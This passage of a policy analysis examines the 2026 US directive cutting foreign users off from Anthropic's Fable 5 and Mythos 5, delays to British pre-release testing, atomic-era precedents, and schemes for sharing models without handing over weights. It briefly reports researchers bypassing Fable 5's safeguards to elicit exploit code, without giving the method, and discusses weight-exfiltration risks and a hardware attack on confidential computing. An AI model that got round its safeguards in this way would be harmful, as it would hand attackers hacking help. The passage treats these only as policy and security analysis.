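Three days later, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, directed Anthropic to suspend access to both models for "any foreign national", inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone, as its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) announced the same day.

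Allies therefore had at most a few hours' warning. They used the models on Anthropic's computers and had no copies of their own. A bank halfway through checking its software would have kept its list of flaws but lost the model helping to repair them. It could still have used Anthropic's older public models, which the order didn't cover.

The wording that RUSI quotes from Lutnick's letter makes no exception for NATO, AUKUS or the Five Eyes. Under that wording, an American living in Paris could have kept using Fable 5, but the AISI staff who had helped test its safeguards before release could not. Unlike earlier American rules, such as the 2025 control on model weights, the June directive did not distinguish between allies and rivals.

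### The flaw and the law

The directive followed a report by researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner. They had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws despite its safeguards, and in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Lutnick's letter gave no details of the security concern, and Anthropic complained that officials had provided only verbal evidence.

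Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the discovery was minor. When the company repeated the work with other models, several less capable ones found the same flaws. Every model it tried, including its own small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had a strong commercial reason to play down the problem, but these are specific results that other researchers could check. The paper also reports that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, examined the safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

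The directive's legal basis was export-control law. Lutnick's letter referred to "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security, a phrase from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The directive covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, much as the deemed-export rule does. But it treated using a model on the company's computers as an export, contrary to the department's earlier advice on cloud software. The department withdrew the directive after 18 days, so whether such use counts as an export remains an open question.

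Commerce issued the directive ten days after Trump had disclaimed compulsory licensing in an executive order. The two don't formally conflict, because the disclaimer limits only what that section of the order authorises, and Commerce was using older powers. A developer could volunteer for the White House's preview and still receive a binding order from another department. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the directive as an escalation in the use of export controls.

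### Americans got Mythos 5 back first

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies, according to *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026). CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026) reports that the letter granting permission called them "trusted partners". The letter didn't mention Fable 5.

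The department lifted the controls on both models four days later, after reviewing its national security concerns (Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also interrupted harmless programming work more often for users everywhere.

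When Commerce lifted the controls, it removed the legal barrier to supplying Mythos 5, but the allied organisations in Glasswing didn't immediately regain access. On 30 June Anthropic was still "coordinating" with the US government over which of its remaining partners, American and foreign, to supply. AISI, at least, was testing the model again in July.

Anthropic also promised to give the US government expanded early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It promised to assign staff to work alongside government testers and to provide computing power for their research. It would also tell officials about serious flaws in its safeguards and show them its reports on attackers before publishing them. It made no matching promises to allied governments.

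OpenAI faced similar pressure but received no public order. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners approved in coordination with the US government, and it planned a wider release within weeks, according to 9to5Mac. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC story, reports that the administration had asked for the restriction.

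Two people told CNBC in July that the administration was now deciding which organisations got the newest models. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) takes this to mean that Anthropic and OpenAI needed government approval for their cyber programmes' partner lists. A White House official denied that the government approved releases. Both accounts could be close to the truth, because the executive order provides for choosing partners jointly, and a company that had just lost its main product for 19 days would be reluctant to include a partner that officials disliked.

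### Washington asked Britain's testers to wait

AISI has no legal right to test American models, but companies have let it do so since Britain founded it in 2023. In April 2024, the British and American governments agreed that their testing bodies would work together. Later that year, the two bodies jointly tested an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model before their release. The governments promised further cooperation in a wider technology agreement in September 2025. Neither agreement is binding, and neither requires companies to provide their models or the US government to let them do so.

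When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, AISI had not tested it. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) describes the model as limited to vetted partners, and Anthropic's announcement specified that all were American organisations. According to ITPro, AISI had never before missed the pre-release tests of an Anthropic model. People familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that the decision had caused concern in the British government (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*).

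The public learned of the White House's role on 24 September, two days after Trump met the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, in New York. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, relays Politico's report that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from AISI until the United States had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. Unlike the June directive, this was a request, with no sign of legal force. Anthropic appears to have complied, and Kelly notes that by then it had twice in a month declined to submit a model to AISI.

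A senior American official told Politico that Washington wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. The official gave the reason as "Because they're American companies" and said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Earlier that month, however, the British government had said that AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release, which is hard to reconcile with that policy. American testers may already have finished with that model. If not, the policy was either newer than the official claimed or not applied to everyone.

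On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) reports that representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic didn't immediately respond to Reuters' questions about the change, so the reason for it isn't clear. On 9 October Trump's AI task force had told developers to report security incidents involving their models, and Reuters saw signs that the administration was becoming more open to safety rules. Butcher reports that Britain, meanwhile, was preparing to call for international regulation of AI.

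The reversal seems to have had a practical effect. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published in December, includes results from a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's next model in the series.

### Were there good reasons for the restrictions?

Anthropic argued in June that a narrow flaw in a model's safeguards was no reason to withdraw a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It thought new releases would practically stop if the government made every company withdraw models over such flaws. It supported giving the government power to block unsafe models, but wanted a law that set out a fair and transparent process based on technical evidence.

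The department had a better case for caution than this suggests. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, so only the safeguards kept the public from using the most capable hacking model available. Anthropic itself expected someone would probably find a general way around them eventually. Officials who believed this had already happened would have had good reason to act before investigating.

Excluding foreigners was still a strange remedy, because American criminals could have exploited any failure of Fable 5's safeguards as easily as foreign criminals could. The department probably framed the directive this way because export law gave it power over foreigners' access, not because it thought British or Japanese users were especially dangerous. The directive contained the danger only because Anthropic couldn't tell foreign users from Americans and had to shut everyone out.

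Greenberg Traurig advises AI companies to consider whether they need ways to check users' nationality. If they adopt such checks, a future directive could cut off foreign users while American customers kept their access. Washington would then face less domestic pressure to lift the directive, and allies might wait longer to regain access than they did in June.

The September request was meant to secure American systems first, which makes sense up to a point. A model that finds flaws in widely used software gives an advantage to whoever has it first, and a government will want to repair its own networks before more people learn what the model can do. But AISI is a small group of specialists in a close ally, and it could have worked at the same time as the Americans without delaying their repairs. It also looks for the kind of weakness that alarmed Washington in June. AISI had helped test Fable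 5 and the Amazon technique still got through, so adding a tester doesn't guarantee that every weakness will be found, but removing an experienced one makes such surprises more likely.

RUSI accepts that governments may have legitimate reasons to examine models before release and that companies may reasonably give some users more access than others. It mainly objects that outsiders can't see the criteria. The EU's AI Act also lets officials demand access to models and evaluate them, but those legal powers are published, whereas the American system depends on a classified threshold. RUSI also warns that without a common standard, each company has to negotiate with the US government alone and can't easily refuse. Allies have even less influence over those negotiations because they aren't party to them.

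### Who has access in December 2026?

Anyone in a country that Anthropic serves can use Fable 5.2, which has the public safeguards. Mythos 5.2 is open to vetted organisations that work on cybersecurity or the life sciences. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* invites them to apply through two verification programmes and doesn't restrict applicants by nationality or country. In September, the company offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, but security teams can now apply for that model too.

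Some organisations can also benefit from a Mythos model without using it directly. In August Anthropic added Mythos 5 to Claude Security, its product for finding flaws in code, and said it would soon supply the model through other companies' defensive tools (Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026)). Claude Security now runs on Mythos 5.2.

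Anthropic doesn't publish a list of approved organisations, so it isn't clear whether ENISA, NATO or the Japanese banks have the newest version. The executive order of 2 June still provides for the US government to see a covered model first and help choose who gets it next. A European agency that meets all of Anthropic's published conditions could therefore still have to wait for reasons neither the company nor the US government explains.

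## Can allies rely on the United States to keep sharing?

The Commerce Department's ban on foreign users in June 2026 lasted 18 days. In the nearest precedent for an ally that depends on American AI, the United States shut Britain out of most atomic weapons research for about 12 years after the Second World War, although British scientists had helped build the bomb and two presidents had promised to keep cooperating.

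### How Britain lost American atomic help

Britain was at first ahead of the United States in atomic bomb research. In July 1941 a British report set out the steps needed to make a uranium bomb, and President Franklin Roosevelt later proposed a joint project. According to Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*, the British showed no enthusiasm because they thought they had the better science. A year later the American project had grown enormously. Britain, which couldn't spare the steel or skilled workers for even a pilot plant, now needed the partnership more than the Americans did.

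Britain obtained three promises:

- In the Quebec Agreement of August 1943, the two countries pooled their work and agreed that neither would use the bomb without the other's consent.
- At Hyde Park in September 1944, Roosevelt and Winston Churchill agreed that "full collaboration" would continue after the war until both sides chose to end it.
- In November 1945 President Harry Truman and the British and Canadian prime ministers signed a note calling for "full and effective cooperation".

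Roosevelt told nobody in his government about the Hyde Park promise, and when a British officer raised it after Roosevelt's death, the Americans couldn't find their copy. According to Arneson's State Department memo, *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, Truman told the British that the 1945 note covered only basic science and that nobody had told him otherwise when he signed it.

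In August 1946 Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, or McMahon Act, under which passing on "restricted data" could carry the death penalty. Congress had passed it without knowing about the Quebec Agreement, which officials had to disclose to the congressional atomic energy committee in 1947. According to UK Defence Journal, the act in effect treated the agreement as a commitment by Roosevelt's administration alone.

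Spying made Congress more cautious. While it was debating the bill, news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, and British authorities arrested Alan Nunn May, a physicist who had worked on the wartime project in Montreal. The bill's "Dissemination of Information" section became "Control of Information".

Klaus Fuchs did far more damage, but his spying can't explain the 1946 act because it hadn't yet been discovered. Fuchs was a German refugee who became a British citizen, received a British clearance and worked at Los Alamos, where he collected bomb secrets for the Soviet Union. Britain arrested him in February 1950, while the two governments were discussing closer cooperation. Dean Acheson, the US secretary of state, recalled that the talks went into a "deep freezer".

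Historians disagree about how much the Fuchs case affected atomic cooperation. Brown thinks it ended any small prospect of a joint programme. The UK government's *What's the Context?* (2020), written by one of its historians, argues that the case didn't fundamentally change cooperation. Both could be right, since little cooperation remained after the McMahon Act.

### What restored cooperation in 1958

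Britain secretly began its own bomb programme in January 1947, and Brown concludes that it did so partly because it distrusted the United States. It tested an atomic bomb in October 1952, but the Americans exploded a far more powerful thermonuclear device a month later. Britain successfully tested its own thermonuclear device in November 1957. In July 1958 the two countries signed the Mutual Defence Agreement, which let them exchange weapon designs. At the first technical meeting that August, the Americans described nine designs and the British seven.

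One explanation is that Britain regained access by showing that it could manage without American help. Congress limited the exchange of weapons data to countries that had already made substantial progress towards their own weapons, and only Britain qualified. Another explanation is that Sputnik, the Soviet satellite launched in October 1957, made American officials feel vulnerable and keen to pool efforts. Within days of the launch, Prime Minister Harold Macmillan wrote to President Dwight Eisenhower, a wartime friend, to propose that their countries do so.

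Ball (1995), in *Military nuclear relations between the United States and Great Britain*, doubts that the break was as complete as the law implied. The two air forces stayed close throughout, and from 1955 they were carrying out plans to equip British bombers with American nuclear weapons. But Ball also finds that Britain's nuclear force was already becoming subordinate to the American one.

Britain probably needed its own weapons to get a full exchange with the United States, given the condition that Congress set. But Sputnik better explains the timing, because five years had passed since Britain's first atomic test without such an exchange.

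An ally cut off from American AI would find it harder to repeat what Britain did. British scientists had brought know-how home from the Manhattan Project, but a government that only sends questions to a hosted model learns almost nothing about how to build one. The 1958 agreement didn't end the uncertainty either, and Nonproarchive's *The Shifting Dynamics of UK-US Nuclear Weapons Cooperation* (2024) finds that cooperation rose and fell afterwards. Still, the agreement has lasted 68 years, and the two governments extended it indefinitely in 2024.

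### Doubts about Washington since 2025

In early March 2025 the United States paused intelligence sharing with Ukraine, which had been using the intelligence to target Russian forces. John Ratcliffe, the CIA director, said President Donald Trump wanted to know that Ukraine's president was serious about peace, according to *Trump Administration Also Pauses Flow of Intelligence to Ukraine* (2025). On 11 March the United States agreed to resume sharing after Ukraine accepted a US proposal for a month-long ceasefire (Michigan Public, 2025). Carleton University's *U.S. Intelligence Sharing with Ukraine* treats the episode as evidence that the United States can use intelligence as leverage. Ukraine isn't a treaty ally, but the pause showed how quickly such pressure can work on a country that has no substitute for US intelligence.

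Canada has been an American intelligence partner since the 1940s. In February 2025 the Financial Times reported that Peter Navarro, Trump's trade adviser, wanted to remove Canada from the Five Eyes to put pressure on it. Navarro called the report "crazy stuff" (CTV News' *'Crazy stuff:' Trump adviser denies report U.S. wants to push Canada out*), and Canada is still a member. National Magazine's *Former Canadian spies rattled by what they see south of the border* also describes a worry that the CIA might begin to treat Canada as a target.

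CBS News reported in August 2025 that Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, had barred American agencies from sharing information about the Russia–Ukraine peace talks with the other Five Eyes members. Her directive of 20 July marked all such information NOFORN, meaning it could not be released to foreign nationals. According to Meduza's *U.S. stops sharing intelligence on Russia–Ukraine talks with Five Eyes allies* (2025), the directive didn't cover operational military intelligence. Governments often keep their negotiating positions from allies, so the directive is weaker evidence of a break than the pause in intelligence sharing with Ukraine.

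Buyers of the American F-35 fighter began to worry in March 2025 that Washington could disable their aircraft remotely. The Pentagon's F-35 office denied that the aircraft has a "kill switch", but most buyers still depend on the United States for software updates, spare parts and the data files that help the aircraft recognise threats. Without this support, an F-35 would still fly but would become less useful over months, whereas a hosted AI model would stop working as soon as the United States cut off access.

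Trump's push to acquire Greenland turned doubts about American reliability into a crisis between NATO members. In January 2025 he refused to rule out using force to take the island from Denmark. A year later he threatened tariffs on eight European countries that opposed him. He then ruled out force, and dropped the tariff threat after talks with NATO's secretary general. In any negotiation over the island, Denmark would have been dealing with the country that supplied its fighter jets, cloud services and best AI models.

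Public opinion has followed. In a European Council on Foreign Relations poll published in January 2026, only 16% of EU respondents regarded the United States as an ally. But distrust doesn't always make people want to leave an alliance. The Lowy Institute found in 2025 that only 36% of Australians trusted the United States to act responsibly, while 80% still thought the alliance important for their security. In a Pew survey that year, 59% of Canadians named the United States as their country's greatest threat, and 55% named it as their most important ally.

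### Allies that now share less

In April 2025 the two Dutch intelligence services had not reduced cooperation with the United States, and one source told Dutch journalists that it was essential in some matters (DutchNews' *Security services still sharing data with US despite concerns* (2025)). By October the heads of both services were openly saying that they sometimes withheld information and now decided case by case what to share. They cited human rights and the politicisation of intelligence (DutchNews' *Dutch intelligence services now share less information with US* (2025)).

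The Dutch intelligence services were also exchanging more raw data with a group of European services that includes those of Britain, Germany, France and Poland. Neither Dutch director could rule out that data about Dutch citizens still reached the United States. CIA Director Ratcliffe travelled to Europe later that month to calm these concerns, according to Grey Dynamics' *Netherlands' Reduction of Intel Sharing with U.S. Reflects Larger Trend*.

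Britain reportedly stopped giving the United States intelligence about suspected drug boats in the Caribbean because it believed American strikes on them were illegal and didn't want to be complicit (Bertrand, 2025, *UK suspends some intelligence sharing with US over boat strike concerns*). US Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that nothing had impeded American operations and that Britain hadn't raised concerns with him (Reuters, 2025, *Rubio denies reporting that UK cut off intel sharing over boat strikes*). The British government declined to comment on intelligence but called the United States its "closest ally" (Washington Examiner, 2025, *UK stops sharing some intel with US over drug vessel strikes*). Neither response rules out a suspension limited to intelligence about these boats.

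Canada kept working with the US Coast Guard but told Washington not to use Canadian intelligence to target boats (Just Security's *Early Edition* (2025)). Canada has no way to enforce that condition once the United States has the information. A government that supplied model weights for defensive use only would have the same problem.

### Four ways to depend less on Washington's goodwill

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argues that middle powers should import American models under government-backed agreements. With Sam Winter-Levy, Liam Patell and Sarosh Nagar, he has also proposed an American programme to export AI to allies. Leicht's *Import Imperatives* distinguishes three risks: a supplier might raise its prices, limit supply when computing power is scarce, or cut a country off completely.

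He suggests a different remedy for each. Software that works with several companies' models would limit price rises. Data centres in several countries, including some at home, would reduce the risk of a squeeze. A state could prepare for a cut-off by running its most sensitive applications on its own secure computers, and European allies could keep a weaker developer such as Mistral as a fallback.

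Buying from several suppliers protects customers much better against a company withdrawing access to its models than against the US government restricting it. A bank that had prepared to switch from Anthropic to OpenAI would have coped with the June directive, which named only Anthropic's models, but that preparation would not have helped if the Commerce Department had sent OpenAI the same letter.

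Allies' second option is to bargain as a group. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) warned that aligning with a superpower doesn't guarantee access to the newest models in a crisis. Nine days later, the Commerce Department cut off access for all foreign users. The paper recommends that middle powers share threat information, build joint response teams and negotiate with AI companies as a bloc, because those companies want trusting customers and stable markets. However, a promise from Anthropic to such a bloc would not commit the US government.

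The Blueprint and other proposals for building models jointly aim to end allies' dependence on the United States. Leicht thinks such efforts will fail, because even the most ambitious middle-power projects promise only to match the computing capacity that the United States had a year earlier. He also fears that governments would justify the expense by forcing their own companies to use inferior models. A project good enough to serve as a fallback could still be worth having, if its members were honest that it was only a fallback.

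The fourth option is to rely on open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw once a country has downloaded them. The Tony Blair Institute's *Open Source* (2026) argues that most of AI's value will come from adapting and using models, so governments should invest in data, tools and skills instead of building national models. Ukraine's acting digital minister writes in the foreword that his country chose Google's open Gemma for its national model. Gemma would keep running through a pause like the one in March 2025 if Ukraine had its own computers to run it on.

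The institute accepts that open models don't remove dependence on a few makers of chips and cloud services. Chinese models account for 50% to 60% of recent adoption of new open models, so a country that switches to open models might depend less on the United States but more on China. Leicht adds that open models are usually a generation behind, and that developers could stop releasing them. Open models suit translation and office work better than urgent cyber defence.

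### What could a guarantee consist of?

| Guarantee | Who could enforce it | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| A contract with the developer | A court or arbitrator, usually by awarding money | An American government order would probably excuse the developer |
| An agreement with the president | Nobody outside the US government | The president or a successor abandons it |
| An American law | American courts, in some cases | Congress changes it, or an emergency exception applies |
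| Data centres in the allied country | The host government | The computers are much less useful without a current model |
| Money held by a third party | Whoever holds the money | It pays for the loss but doesn't restore access |
| A stored copy of an older model | The ally | The model ages, and the supplier must trust the ally with the weights |

Roosevelt's promises were agreements with a president, and Congress overrode them without knowing they existed. A modern agreement should at least be public, but that alone wouldn't make it reliable. The United States signed a technology agreement with Britain in September 2025, then suspended it that December over unrelated trade disputes. Leicht praises much of the agreement as a model for import deals but notes that it has stalled.

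The Pentagon already has security of supply arrangements with more than a dozen countries, under which each side promises to help the other obtain urgent defence goods. These arrangements aren't binding, but they create a routine for deciding whose order comes first. Extending them to AI computing would help with a shortage, though not with a deliberate cut-off.

A law would be stronger. Congress has named favoured allies in legislation before, most recently for the AUKUS exemption. It could require the Commerce Department to give listed allies 30 days' notice and written reasons before suspending a model, except in an emergency. Officials would be tempted to call every case an emergency, so each use of the exception would need to expire after perhaps a week unless a senior official renewed it in writing. Foreign governments would still find it hard to sue. The developer would have better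 standing, but it might be reluctant to sue because it needs the US government's goodwill.

Only the guarantee in the last row of the table keeps a model running without anyone's cooperation, so it is the one the United States would be least willing to give.

### Washington's reasons for caution

American officials can point to real leaks. Nunn May, Fuchs and Donald Maclean all had British approval to handle atomic secrets, and there were later breaches in Canada and Japan. But Fuchs collected many of his secrets at an American laboratory with American guards, so his case is a better argument for checking a partner's vetting than for refusing to share.

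Americans can also complain that allies free-ride. The United States still accounts for roughly 60% of NATO members' combined defence spending, although some of that pays for forces in Asia. American investors have likewise paid for the strongest models. An ally that wanted guaranteed access without contributing money, electricity or secure data centres would be asking those investors to bear most of the risk. The import deals Leicht proposes address this complaint better than a simple right of access, because allies would pay.

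Ties to China are harder to settle, since allies want to set their own trade policy. In January 2026 Canada agreed to admit up to 49,000 Chinese electric cars a year at a low tariff, and President Trump threatened a 100% tariff on Canadian goods if Canada went further. Car imports have little effect on the security of model weights, and a contractor's links to Chinese intelligence would matter much more. Washington would be more persuasive if it kept trade disputes separate from security concerns.

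Washington said it made British testers wait in September because it had to secure its own systems first. That justifies a short delay, and allies would accept one more readily if they knew how long it would last. Britain and the Netherlands have both reserved the right to withhold information when their own law or interests require it, so they can't expect unconditional sharing from Washington.

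### Would a cut-off hurt the United States enough to deter it?

Uranium once gave Britain influence over American policy. In July 1946 the two countries began splitting new supplies of ore equally. By 1947 Britain had far more than it could use, while the American bomb programme was running short. According to Arneson, Washington reopened negotiations that November largely to get the ore. In January 1948 Britain gave up most of its surplus and its right to be consulted about using the bomb, in return for information in nine limited areas. Once the Americans had secured the ore, Britain's requests for fuller cooperation got nowhere.

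Allies have more lasting advantages today. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korean companies make most of the fast memory that AI chips need. Customers keep needing products and repairs from these companies, which gives allies more leverage than a stockpile that the other side needs only once. But chipmakers could run for months on the machines and parts they already have, whereas Washington can cut off access to a hosted model in hours. ASML also depends on American components, so the United States could retaliate by withholding them.

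The United States also relies on some partners' intelligence more than others'. American officials said that losing British information about drug boats would not seriously weaken their operations, according to The Week's *UK, Colombia halt intel to US over boat attacks*. Colombia, which also announced that it would stop sharing, had supplied about 85% of the usable intelligence for the American task force in the region. A smaller partner can matter more than a close ally if it has something the United States can't get elsewhere.

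Leicht calls a complete cut-off a "nuclear option" that would ruin the exporting country's credibility and its companies' business for a long time. That seems right for a long, deliberate cut-off, but a short one costs much less. If an ally spends $2 billion a year on American AI, an 18-day interruption costs the suppliers about $99 million in sales, and less if customers catch up on their work afterwards. But if the ally then permanently moves a quarter of its spending elsewhere, the suppliers lose $500 million every year.

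The threat of losing customers would therefore deter Washington only if those customers had an alternative supplier and if officials considered sales when they saw a security risk. In June 2026 the Commerce Department accepted the loss of Anthropic's American customers as well as its foreign ones. Mutual dependence may prevent a cut-off lasting years, but a hospital or bank in an allied country still needs a way to work without its American model for a few weeks.

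## Can a model be shared without handing over its weights?

An ally that holds a model's weights can keep using the model even during a dispute with the supplier, so suppliers are reluctant to hand them over. Engineers and policy researchers have proposed several arrangements that let a partner use a model while the weights stay encrypted or in the supplier's custody. Each arrangement requires the partners to trust something else instead, such as a chip maker or the government of the country where the computers are located.

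### Hosted access from one guarded site

Companies already sell hosted access on a huge scale. Partners get each new model immediately and need few chips of their own, but they have to trust the host not to read their questions or cut them off. The Commerce Department cut partners off in June 2026.

A host can slow down a thief by limiting how fast data can leave the building, as the SL5 draft proposes. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had begun to do this for systems that hold its weights. But the model's answers leave by the same route as stolen weights would. At about four bytes per token, a link of one megabit per second carries about 31,000 tokens a second. That is enough to send 50 tokens a second to each of about 600 people, which would suit a small team of cyber defenders in each allied country. Serving 100,000 people at once would take 160 megabits per second, and a thief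 who took over that link could copy a two-terabyte model in 28 hours. The limit therefore protects a model much better when a few specialists use it than when whole civil services do.

### A sealed installation on a partner's soil

A supplier can also put its own locked machines in a partner's building. Google sells a version of its Google Distributed Cloud system that has no outside connection. Shirodkar (2025), a Google vice-president, describes installations ranging from a single server to hundreds of racks. In November 2025 Google Cloud (2025) announced that NATO's communications agency had ordered the disconnected version for a training and analysis centre. The centre, in Bydgoszcz, Poland, will use it for classified work, according to Breaking Defense (2025). The package includes Google's Gemini, though perhaps not every AI feature. Britain's defence ministry had signed a similar deal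 several months earlier, according to Computer Weekly's *Google wins multimillion-pound contract to supply sovereign cloud services to Nato*.

NATO's questions would never leave the building, and Google couldn't switch the model off remotely. But NATO would depend on Google for newer models, and Google would have to trust the people in Bydgoszcz not to take the servers apart.

A supplier that wanted more control could lease the model. The machines running it would stop unless they received a new digital permit before the old one expired. If each permit lasted 30 days and a courier replaced it every week, the partner would always have at least 23 days left, enough to outlast the 18-day ban of June 2026 but not a long dispute. Software companies have sold expiring licences for decades, and customers have often found ways round them, so a lease on a frontier model would be only as secure as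 the hardware that enforced it.

### Hardware that proves what it is running

Some chips can run a model without letting the machine's owner read it, a technique called confidential computing. It works roughly like this:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret signing key into the chip.
2. When the machine starts, the chip computes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs the result.
3. The supplier checks the signature and the fingerprint. If it has approved that software, it sends the key that decrypts the weights.
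4. The machine decrypts the weights in protected memory, which its owner can't normally read.

Google has offered a preview of Gemini on Nvidia chips with these features. Nvidia says they protect customers by keeping their questions and training data encrypted. They are also meant to protect the model's owner from unauthorised access or tampering, according to The Paypers' *NVIDIA teams up with Google Cloud to bring AI reasoning to businesses*.

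The protection is weakest against a server owner with tools and time, such as a host government. In October 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published an attack called TEE.fail. They put a device that cost less than $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory, and recovered the secret keys that Intel and AMD processors use to sign their proofs. An attacker with such a key can make an unprotected machine pass for a protected one, and the supplier will then send it the key that decrypts the weights.

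Allies also have to trust the chip makers, which are mostly American. A government that feared American spying would be little reassured by a proof signed with a key that an American company issued.

### Splitting the key among governments

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes that a joint project encrypt its weights and distribute parts of them among its founding members. It suggests nine founders: the Five Eyes countries, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Six of the nine would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the model, so the Five Eyes countries couldn't do it without at least one of the others.

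The usual way to do this is to split the key that decrypts the file, using a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. Suppose five governments want any three of them to be able to open the weights. The key is a number, say 7. A computer picks two more numbers at random, say 3 and 5, and uses all three to define a curve:

f(x) = 7 + 3x + 5x²

It gives each government one point on the curve and then erases the key.

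| Government | x | Its share, f(x) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 15 |
| United Kingdom | 2 | 33 |
| Canada | 3 | 61 |
| Japan | 4 | 99 |
| South Korea | 5 | 147 |

Three points determine a curve of this kind, but infinitely many such curves pass through any two. If the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada combine their shares, they recover the key:

key = 3 × 15 − 3 × 33 + 61 = 7

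Any other group of three governments can do the same with different multipliers. Real systems use keys nearly 80 digits long and a form of arithmetic in which two shares reveal nothing about the key.

If each of five governments independently has a 5% chance of losing its share to a thief in a given year, the chance that thieves get three or more shares is about 0.12%. If each government held a full copy instead, the chance of at least one theft would be 22.6%. Split keys are also a proven technique. Since 2010, seven people from different countries have each held part of a key that could restore a backup of the signing key for the internet's address system, and any five parts are enough.

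The protection ends when the governments run the model. Ordinary chips can't compute on encrypted weights, so three governments have to combine their shares, and the machine then holds the decrypted weights for as long as the model is running. Whoever controls the machine could copy the weights or refuse to shut it down, and the other governments couldn't use their shares to stop it. Forethought wants the split to guard against the United States seizing the project's data centres after creating AGI, but the split wouldn't protect the weights if the model were already running there.

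Protected chips could erase the key every night and require three new approvals each morning, but security would again depend on the chips. Cryptographers can also compute directly on encrypted numbers, though this is still much too slow for a frontier model.

Countries could also divide the running model, each holding some of its layers and passing the intermediate results to the next, so that no site held all the weights. Producing each token would then require a full trip around the sites. On a 30,000-kilometre loop across three continents, the signal would take about 0.15 seconds, so no user could receive more than about seven tokens a second. A 3,000-kilometre loop within Europe would allow about 67. Any site could also stop the model for everyone. In addition, the SL5 draft forbids direct network links between the buildings that hold the weights.

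### Who would run the machines?

Keeping everything in the United States may be the safest way to protect the weights. Belfield (2024) proposes a partnership of the US government, its allies and leading AI companies in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. The computing clusters would be on American soil, and American security agencies would protect the buildings, networks and staff. The US government would probably make the decisions after notifying or consulting the others. Allies could object ("voice") or leave ("exit"). The partnership would follow the example of the F-35 programme, in which a country's tier reflects how much it pays and affects how much technology it receives and when. Belfield rates such a partnership as more secure than a private company's project but less secure than a purely American one.

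Allies could log in to use the finished model, or the partnership could send the weights to licensed companies or agencies in each country, under inspection. Belfield compares the second option to an enrichment plant that ships uranium fuel to power stations. The comparison fails on detecting diversion, because inspectors can weigh uranium and find that some is missing, but a licensed agency that secretly copied the weights would still have all of them.

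If allies could use the model only by logging in, the plan would protect the weights well but make them more dependent on the United States. They would help pay for clusters that they couldn't use without American consent. Belfield replies that allies have leverage because the project would need their chips, talent and energy, and that they could threaten to build a model without the United States. He calls this a second-best option, and the threat would be strongest before the allies had paid.

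In *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024) propose a narrower coalition of allies that would study what hostile states could do with the most advanced AI, partly by building dangerous models on purpose, and develop countermeasures. It would grow out of the British and American testing institutes. They don't think Five Eyes members should be admitted automatically, and they expect American arms-export rules to get in the way. Outside this coalition, they propose a looser group of countries that supply AI hardware, which China could join, and a wider community of testing institutes.

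This plan requires little sharing of weights, because a warning or a software repair is useful even to a country that has never seen the model behind it. But it wouldn't guarantee members a model for their own work, and the deliberately harmful models would need better protection than commercial ones. The plan's core has also proved less reliable than Zelikow and colleagues hoped, since in September 2026 the White House asked companies to withhold new models from the British institute until American tests were done.

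Tiered access is a compromise between having one owner and having many. The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* outlines a European institution whose founders would include the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada. Full members would vote and could use the most tightly secured models. Partial members would pay less and get only cloud-based products and less sensitive research. Members could suspend or expel a country that shared technology without permission.

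The think tank also wants the institution to publish its safer models, license the weights of riskier ones to qualified firms, and run the most dangerous ones only on its own computers. This makes sense for security, but nobody outside the institution would hold a copy of the models whose loss would hurt members most. The institution would cost €30 billion to €35 billion in its first three years. The EU's own initiatives fall far short of a real CERN for AI, according to an opinion piece in Science|Business.

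Forethought tries hardest to limit the host's power. It would put half the data centres in the United States and half in other founding countries. The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to decide most matters but not to release the weights. The leaders of all nine founding members would also have access to kill switches for the data centres. If any one of them could use a switch alone, a single government could stop the project for everyone. In *Open global investment as a governance model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom mentions requiring several parties to agree before disabling the hardware. That would prevent such a veto, but it might be slow in an emergency.

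### Three precedents on foreign soil

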